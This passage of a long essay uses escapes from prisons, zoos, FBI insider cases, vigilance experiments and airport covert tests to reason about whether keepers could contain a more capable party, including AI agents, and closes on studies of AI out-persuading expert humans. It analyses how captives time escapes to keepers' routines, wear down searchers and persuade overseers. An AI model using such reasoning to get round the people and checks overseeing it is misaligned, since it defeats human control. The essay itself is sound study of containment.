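| 2026 | 0 | 14 | 78 |

The first two rows come from Hansard (1994). The 1997 and 2000 figures are the totals in the Ministry of Justice's *Public protection* (2025) minus the escort escapes in Hansard (2001). The last row comes from HMPPS, which reports that no more than four prisoners a year have escaped from inside prison since the year to March 2005. The official counts differ (for 1992–93, one gives 389 escapes in total and another 347), but the trend is far larger than the discrepancies.

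Escapes from inside prisons fell by 86 per cent between 1993 and 1997. The fall began before the reforms. In the 11 months before March 1994, 179 prisoners escaped, a rate of about 195 a year and 37 per cent below the 1992 figure. When Howard removed Lewis, a former prisons minister asked him to acknowledge that Lewis had cut escapes by three quarters, and Howard did.

If escapes had kept falling at the pace of 1992 to 1994, about 20 per cent a year, roughly 98 prisoners would have escaped in the year to March 1997. The actual number was 33. The difference is a rough estimate of how many escapes the reforms prevented that year. It may be too high, because the decline might have sped up anyway, or too low, because the earlier decline began from an unusually bad year.

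Escapes from escorts also fell, although the 1997 figure includes court escorts that the police used to run. The fall in escapes from prisons was therefore not simply a shift to escaping in transit. The second large drop inside prisons, from 30 to four or fewer, came between five and ten years after the Learmont report, so it must be partly due to work that continued after the first burst of spending.

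Eight Category A prisoners escaped from Whitemoor and Parkhurst in four months, but HMPPS counts only two Category A escapes in the 29 years since the year ending March 1997. One happened in the year to March 2012 and the other in the year after.

This could be luck. Hansard's *Prison Escapes* (1996) explains that central records of escapes by category go back only to June 1988, so there is little to compare it with. If Whitemoor and Parkhurst were the only Category A breakouts between then and March 1996, a period of just under eight years, we would expect seven or eight in the next 29 years at the same rate, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 2 per cent. But this calculation overstates the evidence for the reforms, because governments order reforms after a bad run, and an ordinary run often follows a bad one whatever anybody does (regression to the mean).

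The prison population also changed when the Northern Ireland peace agreement of 1998 led to the early release of most IRA prisoners, the group with the most outside help. Both their release and the reforms may have reduced IRA escapes. The fall in escapes among ordinary prisoners, such as car thieves and burglars, is better evidence for the reforms, since no comparable change made these prisoners worse at escaping.

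### Absconding and the choice of prisoners

Absconds rose from 956 in the year to March 1996 to 1,301 in the year to March 2004, while escapes fell from 125 to 49. Absconds began to fall only after that, reaching 57 in the year to March 2025. Measuring from 2004 slightly exaggerates the improvement, but even from 1996 the fall is 94 per cent.

Better fences and cameras cannot explain the fall of more than 90 per cent in absconds, because open prisons have no barrier for a prisoner to overcome. The obvious candidate is stricter selection, which means sending only people who are likely to stay. In Holt's Californian camps, about 10 per cent of all the men escaped, compared with 8 per cent of those with no earlier escape, so replacing every known escaper with a man who had never escaped would have reduced escapes by only about a fifth. If British prisoners are similar, a ban on previous absconders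 could not have produced so large a fall unless the prison service also judged everyone else's risk much more precisely.

The number could also have fallen because the service kept fewer people in open prisons, or kept them there for less time. Where prisoners abscond from also seems to have changed. Full Fact's *How regularly are prisoners going on the run?* reports that only three quarters of absconds in 2012–13 were from open prisons, whereas HMPPS now says that absconding is possible only from open conditions. These explanations would be much easier to separate with yearly figures since 2004 for absconds per 1,000 prisoners in open conditions, broken down by earlier escapes and time left to serve.

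Absconds rose by 37 per cent in the latest year, to 78. Three of the absconders, one of them a convicted murderer, left Leyhill open prison in Gloucestershire on New Year's Day 2026. The Independent's *Inmate charged with New Year’s Day prison escape* describes police footage of two of them walking through a building with their hands in their pockets. Keeping such men in an open prison takes a different skill from building walls, because it depends almost entirely on judging who wants to leave.

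### What the reforms cost

According to Hansard (1997), the government spent about £134 million on the Woodcock and Learmont recommendations over three financial years, 1994–95 to 1996–97. Learmont also wanted minimum standards of physical security for every category of prison, but The Independent reported nine months later that Howard had not introduced them, apparently because his department could not afford the £2 billion they would cost. That is about 15 times what the government spent on the other measures. Escapes from ordinary prisons still fell, so cheaper measures such as audits and searches may have caused much of the drop.

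Tighter security also made life harder for prisoners and their families. Exceptional-risk Category A prisoners were normally allowed only closed visits, with a glass screen between them and their visitors. Howard cut home leave and reported that failures fell by 80 per cent as a result. He rejected Learmont's recommendations for more home leave and televisions in cells. Learmont, whose job was to improve security, had recommended both because prisoners with something to lose are easier to hold.

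The government tightened temporary release again between 2013 and 2015. Releases fell by 40 per cent, from 530,886 to 320,582 a year, and failures fell by 56 per cent, from 370 to 162. But a large ministry study in 2018 linked temporary release, in suitable cases, with slightly less reoffending, and in 2019 the government encouraged governors to use it more. In the latest year prisoners broke the conditions of 925 out of 404,005 releases. The main failure was a late return in 275 of these cases and a known new offence in only 20. The government was in effect accepting some extra failures, which is reasonable when so few involve a known offence.

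Some lapses were unintentional. In September 2023 Daniel Khalife, whom a jury later convicted of spying offences, escaped from Wandsworth prison in London by hiding under a vehicle. The Week's *Daniel Khalife escape* quotes a newspaper's description of a "virtually identical escape" from the same prison in February 2019, when officers also missed a man under a van. *Update on the Independent Investigation into the Escape of Daniel Khalife* (Lammy, 2026), a letter from the justice secretary to a parliamentary committee, reports failings in searches and vehicle escorting, and says the prison should never have given Khalife a kitchen job. Staffing levels were not a direct factor. The government later redirected £100 million to Wandsworth over five years, according to the Great Yarmouth Mercury.

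The national record held, but the same security gap reappeared at one prison. The prison service had some warning of the decline, because it had rated Wandsworth's overall performance a serious concern two months before Khalife escaped. It still audits security at every prison, and 24 of 118 prisons fell below "good" in the results the Ministry of Justice published in July 2025.

### The FBI after Hanssen

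The FBI had just as strong a reason to reform after Hanssen's arrest in 2001. In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported how far the FBI had carried out the 21 recommendations the office had made in its report on Hanssen.

The FBI had centralised the management of spy cases, set up a unit to follow up security violations, and required regular reports on staff working at other agencies, where Hanssen had spent six years unsupervised. The number of people subject to periodic or random polygraph tests had risen from 550 to 18,384 between 2001 and 2005. This was the easiest progress to count, but Ames had passed two polygraph tests while spying.

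Most of the unfinished reforms were meant to help the FBI notice a pattern in scattered warnings. The FBI still had no fully working central file for suspicious information about its employees. Its new unit for finding internal spies also had to run two other programmes, and the FBI refused to let it concentrate on spies. Most background checks no longer included interviews with neighbours and references. The main case computer system, which Hanssen had searched for his own name, still let authorised users open files they had no need to see. The FBI had put off technical changes to that system because it expected a replacement, then abandoned the replacement in January 2005. It expected to finish the next one in December 2009.

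### The analyst at Fort Monmouth

While the Inspector General was preparing this review, the FBI discovered another spy. Leandro Aragoncillo, born in the Philippines, joined an FBI centre in New Jersey as an intelligence analyst in 2004. He passed a polygraph. A credit report showed heavy debts and a large recent repayment, but the FBI did not look into either. He searched the case system daily for material unrelated to his work. Over three and a half months he downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines, 37 of them classified as secret, and passed them to current and former officials there.

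Several colleagues quickly noticed his constant use of a personal mobile phone and thought it odd, but a supervisor dismissed their concerns. On 5 November 2004 an analyst walking past his desk saw that he had searched for "Philippines" and "corruption", and she told the security officer the same day. She said people were more careful about such things since Hanssen. The security officer replied that a spy was unlikely to do this on a screen that faced the room. The security officer never considered checking the system's log, which would have settled the matter.

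In March 2005 the centre reported that Aragoncillo had involved himself in an associate's immigration case. Headquarters treated this as possible misconduct, not spying, and the security officer did not connect it with the searches for another three months. When somebody checked the log in July, the centre informed headquarters immediately and the spy unit took over the same day. The FBI arrested Aragoncillo in September, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

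The FBI acted faster on Aragoncillo than it had on Hanssen, but the delay still did harm. Hanssen's brother-in-law reported suspicious cash in 1990, and the FBI did nothing about it for a decade. In Aragoncillo's case, eight months passed between the analyst's report and the check of the log. The FBI had taught its staff to report what they saw but had not made sure that anyone would act on the reports, so better reporting achieved little until someone checked the log.

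Aragoncillo did not need much skill to do this. He already had access, and he was protected mainly by a colleague's belief that a spy would be more discreet.

### Why prisons improved more clearly

Part of the contrast arises because the prison figures measure results, while the Inspector General assessed whether the FBI had carried out his recommendations. The prisons were not so far ahead by that standard. More than three years after Learmont reported, the prison service still had not fully implemented some of the recommendations it had accepted, and it had only recently revised its security manual. The number of undetected spies might also have fallen sharply, but the FBI had no way to count them.

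Nobody can produce that count, which probably explains much of the real difference. The next roll call reveals that a prisoner is missing, so a governor learns within hours that something has failed. Straw said the public most often judges the prison service by escapes. The FBI can count polygraph tests and training courses, but these numbers can rise for years without spies becoming any easier to find.

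Prompt discovery also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Lewis lost his job nine months after the Parkhurst escape. An FBI director who neglects internal security may have retired long before anyone finds the spy. But fear of punishment cannot have driven all of the prison reform, because Learmont advised against disciplinary proceedings at Parkhurst, and no member of staff at Whitemoor faced formal disciplinary action over the escape there, according to Hansard's *Whitemoor Prison*. The people at the top faced most of the pressure, and they could pay for audits and insist on them.

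Prisons and intelligence services also differ in whom the keepers watch. A prison officer knows that some prisoners would like to leave and can search a cell without accusing anyone, whereas an FBI security officer has to suspect a colleague who may well be innocent. An intelligence service also has to leave some openings, because analysts cannot do their jobs without opening files. Whitemoor suggests that this difference matters less than it seems, though. The officers there knew exactly how dangerous their prisoners were, and daily contact with them still wore away the habit of checking.

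### How far the prison result reaches

The prison reforms are good evidence that keepers can succeed when they are about as capable as the people they contain. They succeeded mainly through audits, searches and equipment, and did not need to become cleverer than the prisoners. The openings model gives some idea of how far this success would extend to containing a more capable party.

Escapes from inside prisons have fallen by at least 98 per cent since 1993. If each opening has a small chance of allowing an escape, and that chance stays the same, the overall chance of escape is roughly proportional to the number of openings. A 98 per cent fall would then correspond to closing about 98 of every 100 openings.

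| Chance of using each opening | 100 openings | 2 openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 19% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 75% |

The reform that nearly eliminates escapes by the first party leaves the second with about a one in five chance of escaping and the third with a three in four chance. The parties are invented, but we can't use British statistics to find out whether a keeper could also contain the second and third, because no British prisoner has been capable enough to test it.

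The reforms also depended on failures that the keepers could recover from. The escapes from Brixton, Whitemoor and Parkhurst each exposed weaknesses that the prison service had overlooked or tolerated, and the police recaptured every prisoner within days of the last two. Keepers can improve this way only if whatever escapes can be recaptured.

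## Zoos: escapes by animals far less capable than their keepers

Zoos recover most of their escapees too. Melbourne's zoos recorded 78 escaped animals, including kangaroos, aardvarks, lizards and pythons, and recovered 66, according to TNT Magazine's *Dozens of animals escape from Melbourne zoos, reports reveals*. Zookeepers have a far larger advantage in general intelligence over their animals than prison officers have over prisoners. If that advantage were enough for containment, zoo animals would almost never escape.

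### One enclosure in seven

The best evidence on how often zoos leave openings comes from Spain. The animal welfare researcher María Fàbregas and her colleagues assessed 1,568 randomly chosen enclosures at 63 zoos, according to *75 percent of Spanish zoos at risk of exotic animals escaping* (2010). They called an enclosure secure only if it passed two tests. First, the barrier had to be complete, well maintained and suited to the species inside. They checked whether the animals could knock it down, climb or jump over it, dig under it, squeeze through it, or leave by a pipe or a visitors' gate, and whether something like a falling tree could breach it. Second, visitors had to be unable to let the animals out, for example by opening an unlocked door. They did not consider planned break-ins.

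By this standard, 221 enclosures, or 14 per cent, were insecure. In 71 per cent of these, the animal could get through or over the barrier by itself, and in the rest a visitor could release it or carry it off. Birds were the group most often kept in insecure enclosures. The press release describes them as the most likely to escape, but the survey did not measure escapes.

Some zoos did much better than others, and 16 of the 63 had no insecure enclosures. The sample had about 25 enclosures per zoo, so if every enclosure had the same 14 per cent chance of being insecure, only one or two zoos would have had none. Small zoos and zoos with few birds would find this easier, but all 16 had evidently closed every opening the assessors knew to look for.

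The assessors found the openings with a list of ten questions, so finding them did not take much intelligence either. The researchers advised zoos not to let animals walk freely around the grounds, to put a barrier at the boundary and to block drains and sewers. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted this advice in *Zoo Security* (Schneier on Security, 2010) and asked, "Isn't all that sort of obvious?" The advice is obvious, which makes the survey good evidence of keeper failure.

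But an animal may live beside an opening for years without using it. A Council of Europe (2011) document on invasive species describes the risk from zoos as low, despite the Spanish results. In the openings model, the survey helps estimate N, the number of openings, but not q, the chance that an animal uses one.

### Counting escapes from the news

In 2025, the Washington Post tried to count zoo escapes. According to BBC Science Focus' *The greatest zoo escapes in history*, the newspaper found 134 in news reports from around the world over the past 130 years, counting only cases where the animal left the grounds. Monkeys and apes accounted for 17, cats for 16, cattle and their relatives for 15, and birds for 14. The period is uncertain, because FlowingData's *History of zoo animal escapes* (2025) describes the data as escapes since 1990 catalogued by the campaign group Born Free USA.

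Primates come first, but the differences are too small to support any ranking. Four groups with the same underlying escape rate would typically differ by more than three escapes by chance. BBC Science Focus nevertheless calls the primates' lead unsurprising, given their intelligence and dexterity.

Ranking species by how well they escape would also require knowing how many of each are held. *Big Cat Safety Issues in the United States* (Garner, 2018) combined four organisations' lists into a set of 359 incidents between 2000 and 2018, nearly half of them escapes. Tigers were involved in 48 per cent of the incidents, cougars in 22 per cent and lions in 14 per cent. Garner found that this order matched the number of each species in captivity, so the percentages don't show that tigers are the best at escaping.

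News coverage distorts the count further. Ed the zebra's eight days on the loose in Tennessee inspired country songs, a children's book and tattoos, according to the opening of the Post's article in LeadingAge Ohio's *Why Humans are Fascinated by Zoo Animal Escapes* (2025). A missing finch rarely gets such attention. *Escaping captivity* (Cassey and Hogg, 2015) examines the risk from zoo escapes in Australia. Birds made up almost half of vertebrate escapes in Australian zoo records from 1870 to 2010, BBC Science Focus reports, but only about 10 per cent of escapes in the Post's count. The Post included only animals that left the grounds, but that should if anything have raised the share of birds, because they can fly over the fence.

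Some reported escapes never happened. Garner judged that 25 of the animals recorded as escaped pets in the big-cat lists were probably wild. Several organisations had listed a cougar killed on a Connecticut highway as a pet, but genetic tests showed that it had walked there from the Dakotas.

Zoos build enclosures to suit the species they hold, so even a complete count of escapes would reflect security matched to each animal. In Rae's *'The highest standards of animal care'*, an official at the Milwaukee County Zoo explains that its barriers are the right height for each animal and that a moat hidden from visitors keeps the cheetahs back.

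The federal regulator does not require American zoos to report escapes, Coyne explains in *Orcas, and Tigers, and Painted Dogs, Oh My!*. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Ollie the bobcat is safely returned*, a spokesman for the Association of Zoos and Aquariums, which then represented 213 facilities, put the number at about five a year. Yet at least 35 animals escaped from the Los Angeles Zoo alone in about five years around 2000, according to Tharoor and Sanburn in *See The Top 12 Zoo Escapes*. Zoos may have improved since then, but the spokesman was probably counting only the more serious escapes.

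### Gates, clamps and storms

Nobody seems to have published a count of zoo escapes by cause, so we have to rely on individual cases. The nearest equivalent is a study of pet birds, *An Influx of Non-Native Bird Species into the Natural Environment*, which analyses 10,395 posts by Japanese owners describing how a bird got out. Words for windows, doors, balconies and entrances made up 27 per cent of the word appearances, and "open" and "carelessness" were also common.

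Keeper failure is clearest when someone leaves a gate open. In November 2013 a zebra at the National Zoo in Washington walked into a yard where an experienced keeper was working, then kicked and bit him. NBC Washington reported that somebody had left the gates and doors open, against the zoo's rules, and that no equipment had failed. The zoo's director said budget cuts had stretched his staff thin, according to Claims Journal (2013). As at the New Orleans jail, the people who set the budget may share responsibility with whoever left the gate open.

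In April 2019 a keeper at the Topeka Zoo in Kansas went into a tiger's outdoor enclosure to clean it while the tiger still had access to it. The tiger came out through an open door and seriously injured her. Great Bend Post's *Topeka Zoo releases detailed, official report on tiger attack* (2019) says witnesses had seen the tiger go in and out through the same door several times that morning. The keeper had worked at the zoo since 2001, and the procedure she missed had prevented attacks there for decades, Claims Journal reported. The tiger did not leave the zoo, and it needed no skill to get through a door that should have been shut.

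Sometimes keepers leave an opening that only certain animals can use. In 1935 a worker at an animal camp on Long Island laid a plank across the moat around the monkey enclosure and forgot to remove it. About 150 rhesus monkeys escaped across it, according to Security Management's *Sneaky Sea Lions and Humbolt Penguin Houdinis*.

It is harder to judge whether a faulty barrier counts as a keeper failure. In 2022 a lion and four cubs at Taronga Zoo in Sydney squeezed through a fence after the clamps joining its cables failed. That was a keeper failure if an ordinary inspection would have revealed the weak clamps. A fatal tiger escape in California is easier to classify. Coyne quotes a zoo registrar who said that the exhibit had a substandard wall and moat, and that inspectors had passed it. A federal audit in 2010 found that inspectors had trouble interpreting their vague guidance and did not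 consistently notice safety problems.

Some zoo animals escape by strength, and others with help from the weather. In 2026 Alice, a 52-year-old elephant in Albuquerque, broke through a steel section of fence, according to WSVN's *Alice the Elephant gets loose, takes weekend stroll at Albuquerque’s BioPark Zoo* (2026). Philadelphia Magazine's *America’s Most Wanted Zoo Animals* reports that a sea lion swam out of her pool at New York's Central Park Zoo when a storm flooded it in 2023, and that a gust of wind carried off a painted stork in San Diego during training for a bird show. Visitor access also matters. TNT Magazine reports that escapes in Melbourne were more common from enclosures open to the public, such as walk-in aviaries.

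### A gorilla in a bear enclosure

General intelligence contributed most clearly to the escapes of Evelyn, a gorilla at the Los Angeles Zoo who got out of her enclosure at least four times in the early 2000s. Once she jumped onto another gorilla's back to get over the wall, and another time she used overgrown vines to cross the moat. Both methods involved seeing that something in the enclosure could serve as a ladder or a rope. She would not be included in the Post's count because she stayed inside the zoo.

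Evelyn's keepers had also made escape easier by letting the vines grow, and the zoo had designed the enclosure for bears, according to Security Management. Her case is useful because it shows how a barrier performed against an animal it was not built for. But gorillas differ from bears in more than intelligence, and a bear with the same idea would have found it harder to grip a vine.

Animals other than apes also escape repeatedly. In February 2023 Ben, an Andean bear at the zoo in Saint Louis, escaped by working at the steel mesh of his enclosure until a cable gave way. The zoo strengthened the mesh with steel clips, and he got out again. It then sent him to a zoo in Texas whose bear enclosure has a moat. Persistence and strength can look much like planning to an observer, so Ben may have solved a problem, or he may have pulled at the mesh until he found a weak point.

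Ape escapes may also have ordinary causes, so an escape is not by itself evidence that the ape outwitted anyone. After a chimpanzee and a spider monkey escaped at the Dallas Zoo in 2011, federal inspectors cited problems with staff numbers and training, CBS News reported.

How long an animal stays free is also a poor test of its intelligence. Honshu, a Japanese macaque, escaped from a Scottish wildlife park in 2024 and stayed free for five days before keepers caught him eating from a bird feeder. A young penguin that escaped in Tokyo, probably by climbing a rock wall, stayed free for 82 days. A flamingo that flew out of a Kansas zoo in 2005 was still free in 2023, when somebody saw it on the Texas coast.

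A fair comparison of escapes by apes and other animals would need the number of escapes per 1,000 animals per year, the type and condition of each barrier, and a record of failed attempts. Zoos could supply most of this from their inventories and maintenance logs. Until they do, the claim that cleverer animals escape more often is plausible but untested.

### Attention or anatomy

One reading of the zoo evidence is that keepers fail despite being far more intelligent than the animals because their attention is limited. People design a gate once but have to lock it every day, and a cleverer keeper might forget just as often. Suppose a zoo has 100 gates, and keepers lock each one twice a day and forget once in 10,000 times. That is an excellent record for a person, but it still means a gate is left unlocked about seven times a year.

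If a second person checked every gate and missed one unlocked gate in 100, a gate would stay unlocked once every 14 years, provided the two people's mistakes are independent. The Topeka zoo already required this inexpensive check for elephants and apes before the tiger attack, and extended it to all carnivores afterward.

British inspections suggest that zoos neglect other precautions too. Government guidance requires four escape drills a year, but *Up to Standard?* cites an earlier analysis by Tyson that found that 36.1 per cent of inspection reports from 2014 to 2019 recorded a failure to meet the standard on carrying out and recording drills. Drills don't keep animals in, and some zoos may have held them without recording them. Still, drills are the kind of routine that staff neglect when they grow complacent, since most drills prepare them for an escape that never happens.

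Incidents involving privately owned big cats were common in the early 2000s, but from 2006 Garner found fewer than five a year, except for a spike in 2008. The cats had not become less capable, and Garner suggests that tighter regulation and better safety information may explain the fall, though owners may also have kept fewer cats.

The other reading is that zoos are a poor test of the advantage, because animals often escape through flight, strength or reach. Because a sparrow can fly, an enclosure that would hold any person might not hold it. If so, zoo escapes partly show what happens when the contained party is better than its keeper at one skill and worse at nearly everything else. An AI agent that is good at finding software flaws and poor at most other things would be in a similar position.

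Birds are the best evidence that an animal's abilities make it harder to contain. But they may escape often because they can fly, because keepers worry less about them, or both. Fàbregas and colleagues found that Spanish zoos usually housed species dangerous to the public securely, while potentially invasive species tended to be housed insecurely. One American accreditation body sorts animals into three classes by how deadly they are and sets perimeter requirements accordingly. Zoos therefore concentrate their effort where an escape would hurt someone. Researchers could separate the effect of flight from that of keepers' lower concern by comparing harmless birds with harmless mammals in enclosures of the same quality.

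I think the first reading better explains the open gates at Washington and Topeka, and the second better explains Alice and the stork. Most of the other cases need both. The monkeys on Long Island escaped because someone forgot a plank and they were agile enough to cross it. Evelyn is the only animal here whose general intelligence clearly made much difference, and even she needed an enclosure that was badly matched to her.

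### What animals don't know about their keepers

None of these animals helped create the lapse that let it escape. The monkeys used a plank that a worker had left behind, and the zebra escaped after budget cuts. At Whitemoor, by contrast, the prisoners gradually wore down the officers who were supposed to search them. A contained party that understands its keepers can create more openings, but zoo escapes provide almost no evidence about how many more.

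A captive that understands its keepers can also time its escape better. Suppose a keeper leaves a gate unlocked for ten minutes once a month. An animal that pushes the gate at one random moment each day has about an 8 per cent chance of finding it open within a year. A prisoner who has worked out that the lapse always happens during the monthly staff meeting can find it open on his first attempt. Animals learn routines too, such as feeding times, but they can't read a staff rota or work out which officer is too embarrassed to report a mistake.

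Zoo animals also do little to hide an escape or prevent recapture. The adult lion and three of the cubs at Taronga went back when staff called them, and the sea lion returned to her pool as the water fell. A zoo can therefore tolerate openings that would be reckless with captives that wanted to stay out, so the Spanish figure of one enclosure in seven is a poor estimate of how often keepers would fail if they tried as hard as they could. A zoo's good record may also depend on its animals never looking for the openings its keepers have left.

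## Experiments on keepers: missing rare events and being persuaded

Inquiries usually blame a skipped bed check or a forgotten gate on careless staff, whom a prison can replace with more careful people. But if almost anyone would start missing things after enough quiet shifts, the prison has to change the job instead. Psychologists have studied how people's attention holds up during long, uneventful watches since the Second World War.

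### Radar operators and a blank clock

During the Second World War, British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines while an operator on board watched a radar screen for faint blips. According to the National Academies' *Workload Transition*, the operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

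In the clock test Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to report it. They missed about 15 per cent of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. This decline took half an hour in people who were still trying, while the complacency that inquiries describe builds up over months or years.

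### When threats are rare

Mackworth's signals vanished after a moment. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a screening image stays in view until the person decides to move on, so a brief lapse of attention should matter less. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested this kind of search. Volunteers looked at pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects, a little like an X-rayed bag, and said whether a tool was among them. They missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

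Real threats are much rarer than that. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches from a smartphone game about baggage screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the banned items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

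People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling threats from harmless objects, or because they want more evidence before raising the alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test these explanations. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change.

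A small model shows why someone might do this. Suppose a screener feels some level of suspicion about each bag. These levels are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for harmless bags and 2 for bags with a threat. The screener stops every bag whose level is above a chosen threshold. Ten bags in 1,000 contain a threat.

| Threshold | Threats missed, out of 10 | Harmless bags stopped, out of 990 |
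|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 157 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 66 |
| 2.0 | 5.0 | 23 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 triples missed threats but cuts total mistakes from about 159 to 28. A screener who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore raise it, but an airport should want it kept low because a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary search.

Searchers also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer.

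In experiments cited by *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and American airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have little voluntary control over this tendency, so telling yourself that the search is important doesn't help much.

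The laboratory results may exaggerate the problem. The smaller studies found larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Many experiments also told people after every image whether they were right, which made the shift larger. In one face-matching task, people became worse at spotting rare mismatches only when they got this feedback. Officers who compare faces with identity cards at a prison gate rarely get such feedback.

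Still, missing rare events seems to be mainly a limit that most people share, and an organisation that relies on one keeper's unbroken attention is at fault. This does not excuse the officers at Dannemora who, according to Sweat, slept through their shift, because the rarity of empty beds can only affect what an officer sees if he looks at the beds.

### What reduces the misses

Rest is the simplest remedy for tired watchers. Mackworth found that people who rested for half an hour between half-hour watches kept detecting signals at close to their initial rate.

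Rare targets are a harder problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also led them to raise more false alarms. For that one, the researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and told people whether each answer was right, then went back to rare targets without feedback.

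In the model above, the bursts lower the threshold, and other methods seem to work the same way. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which experimenters exaggerated how many cancers people had missed, and people then reported cancers too readily. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards for finding rare targets also help, but that rarity influenced people's searches more strongly than the rewards did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which studied inserted test targets, calls the low-prevalence effect "particularly stubborn".

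Adding a second checker can catch more threats than lowering one checker's threshold, for the same rate of false alarms, because the second look adds information. In the model, a screener with a threshold of 1.5 misses 31 per cent of threats and stops 7 per cent of harmless bags. If a second screener looks independently and either can stop the bag, together they miss 10 per cent of threats and stop 13 per cent of harmless bags. A single screener with a threshold low enough to stop 13 per cent of harmless bags would still miss 19 per cent of threats.

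The two people's mistakes have to be independent, as with the double-checked zoo gates. Partners who search together may rely on each other, which could explain why pairs did not help in the experiments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested inserted targets against double screening and found that inserted targets did not improve sensitivity. A keeper who can afford a second checker should probably choose that over inserted targets and have the two checkers work separately.

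### Covert tests at American airports

Unlike volunteers in a laboratory experiment, working guards can be tested without knowing it. In the United States, Department of Homeland Security inspectors try to carry mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints to see whether Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers stop them.

The official failure rates are classified, so the public figures come from leaks. Good Morning America repeats a 2015 ABC News report that screeners failed to stop the inspectors 95 per cent of the time. At a U.S. House hearing, a speaker recalled a leaked 2007 figure of 75 per cent.

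Roth (2015), the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, told Congress that the latest results were consistent across every airport tested. He blamed the failures on technology, procedures and human error, and said, "We found layers of security simply missing." Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the results did not surprise the TSA, because its internal tests had produced similar ones.

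The department then ordered changes, including a training academy for screeners. When the inspector general's office tested checkpoints again, it still found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations (DHS OIG, 2017). The office later told Congress that this round had covered 20 airports, and that the TSA had dealt with the one recommendation from the 2015 tests of its body scanners (DHS OIG, 2019).

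When ABC News asked an unnamed source whether the 2017 failure rate was 80 per cent, the source answered, "You are in the ballpark," according to Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*. The Washington Free Beacon's *DHS Investigation* repeats a CBS News report that put the rate at over 70 per cent. Either figure would be an improvement on the earlier 95 per cent if the two rounds of tests were equally difficult, but the public cannot check whether they were.

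The rarity of real weapons probably contributed to these failures, but it can't account for all of them, because even a perfectly attentive screener can't see an object that the scanner fails to show. The tests measure the whole checkpoint, so nobody can tell from the leaked rates how much of the failure came from the people.

The tests do provide some evidence about capability. The TSA had complained that earlier testers were specially trained, Techdirt reports, but Roth said the testers in his 2015 round had no "special knowledge or training". Unskilled people could therefore get through. Skill may still matter, but if ordinary testers succeed 95 per cent of the time, even a perfect smuggler can do only 5 points better, so the effect of skill would become visible only after the checkpoint improved.

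### Judging who is lying

Many keepers also have to judge people. A prison officer decides whether a prisoner is faking illness, and a security officer decides whether a colleague's explanation is true. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would usually have given 50 per cent. They recognised 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies.

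Police officers, judges and others whose work exposes them to lies were no better than non-experts at detecting lies when both groups judged the same statements. They were perhaps more suspicious, but people who are only more suspicious catch more lies by also rejecting more true statements. People were also more inclined to believe someone they were talking to than someone they only observed.

At this level of accuracy, a keeper's impression is almost useless for finding a rare liar. Suppose one employee in 100 is lying at a security interview. By Bond and DePaulo's percentages, an interviewer would accuse about 39 of the 100, and the chance that any one of those accused was lying would be 1.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent before the interview.

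Training interviewers to watch for better signs may not help much. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared the signs people rely on with those that accompany lies, and found that people fail mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly. Keepers do better by checking facts, as the CIA eventually did with Ames's bank records. Since people's accuracy is already close to chance, a more skilful liar can't reduce it much further, but might still make them more trusting.

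### Expert persuaders against AI

A contained party can also change what a keeper believes or wants. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports experiments comparing AI systems with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Its four studies covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

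In the first three studies, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted with either an AI or a human who argued for it. The researchers did not tell participants which. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes, after which they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

| Persuader | Number of people | Gain in agreement over the control group |
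|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | – | about 13 points |

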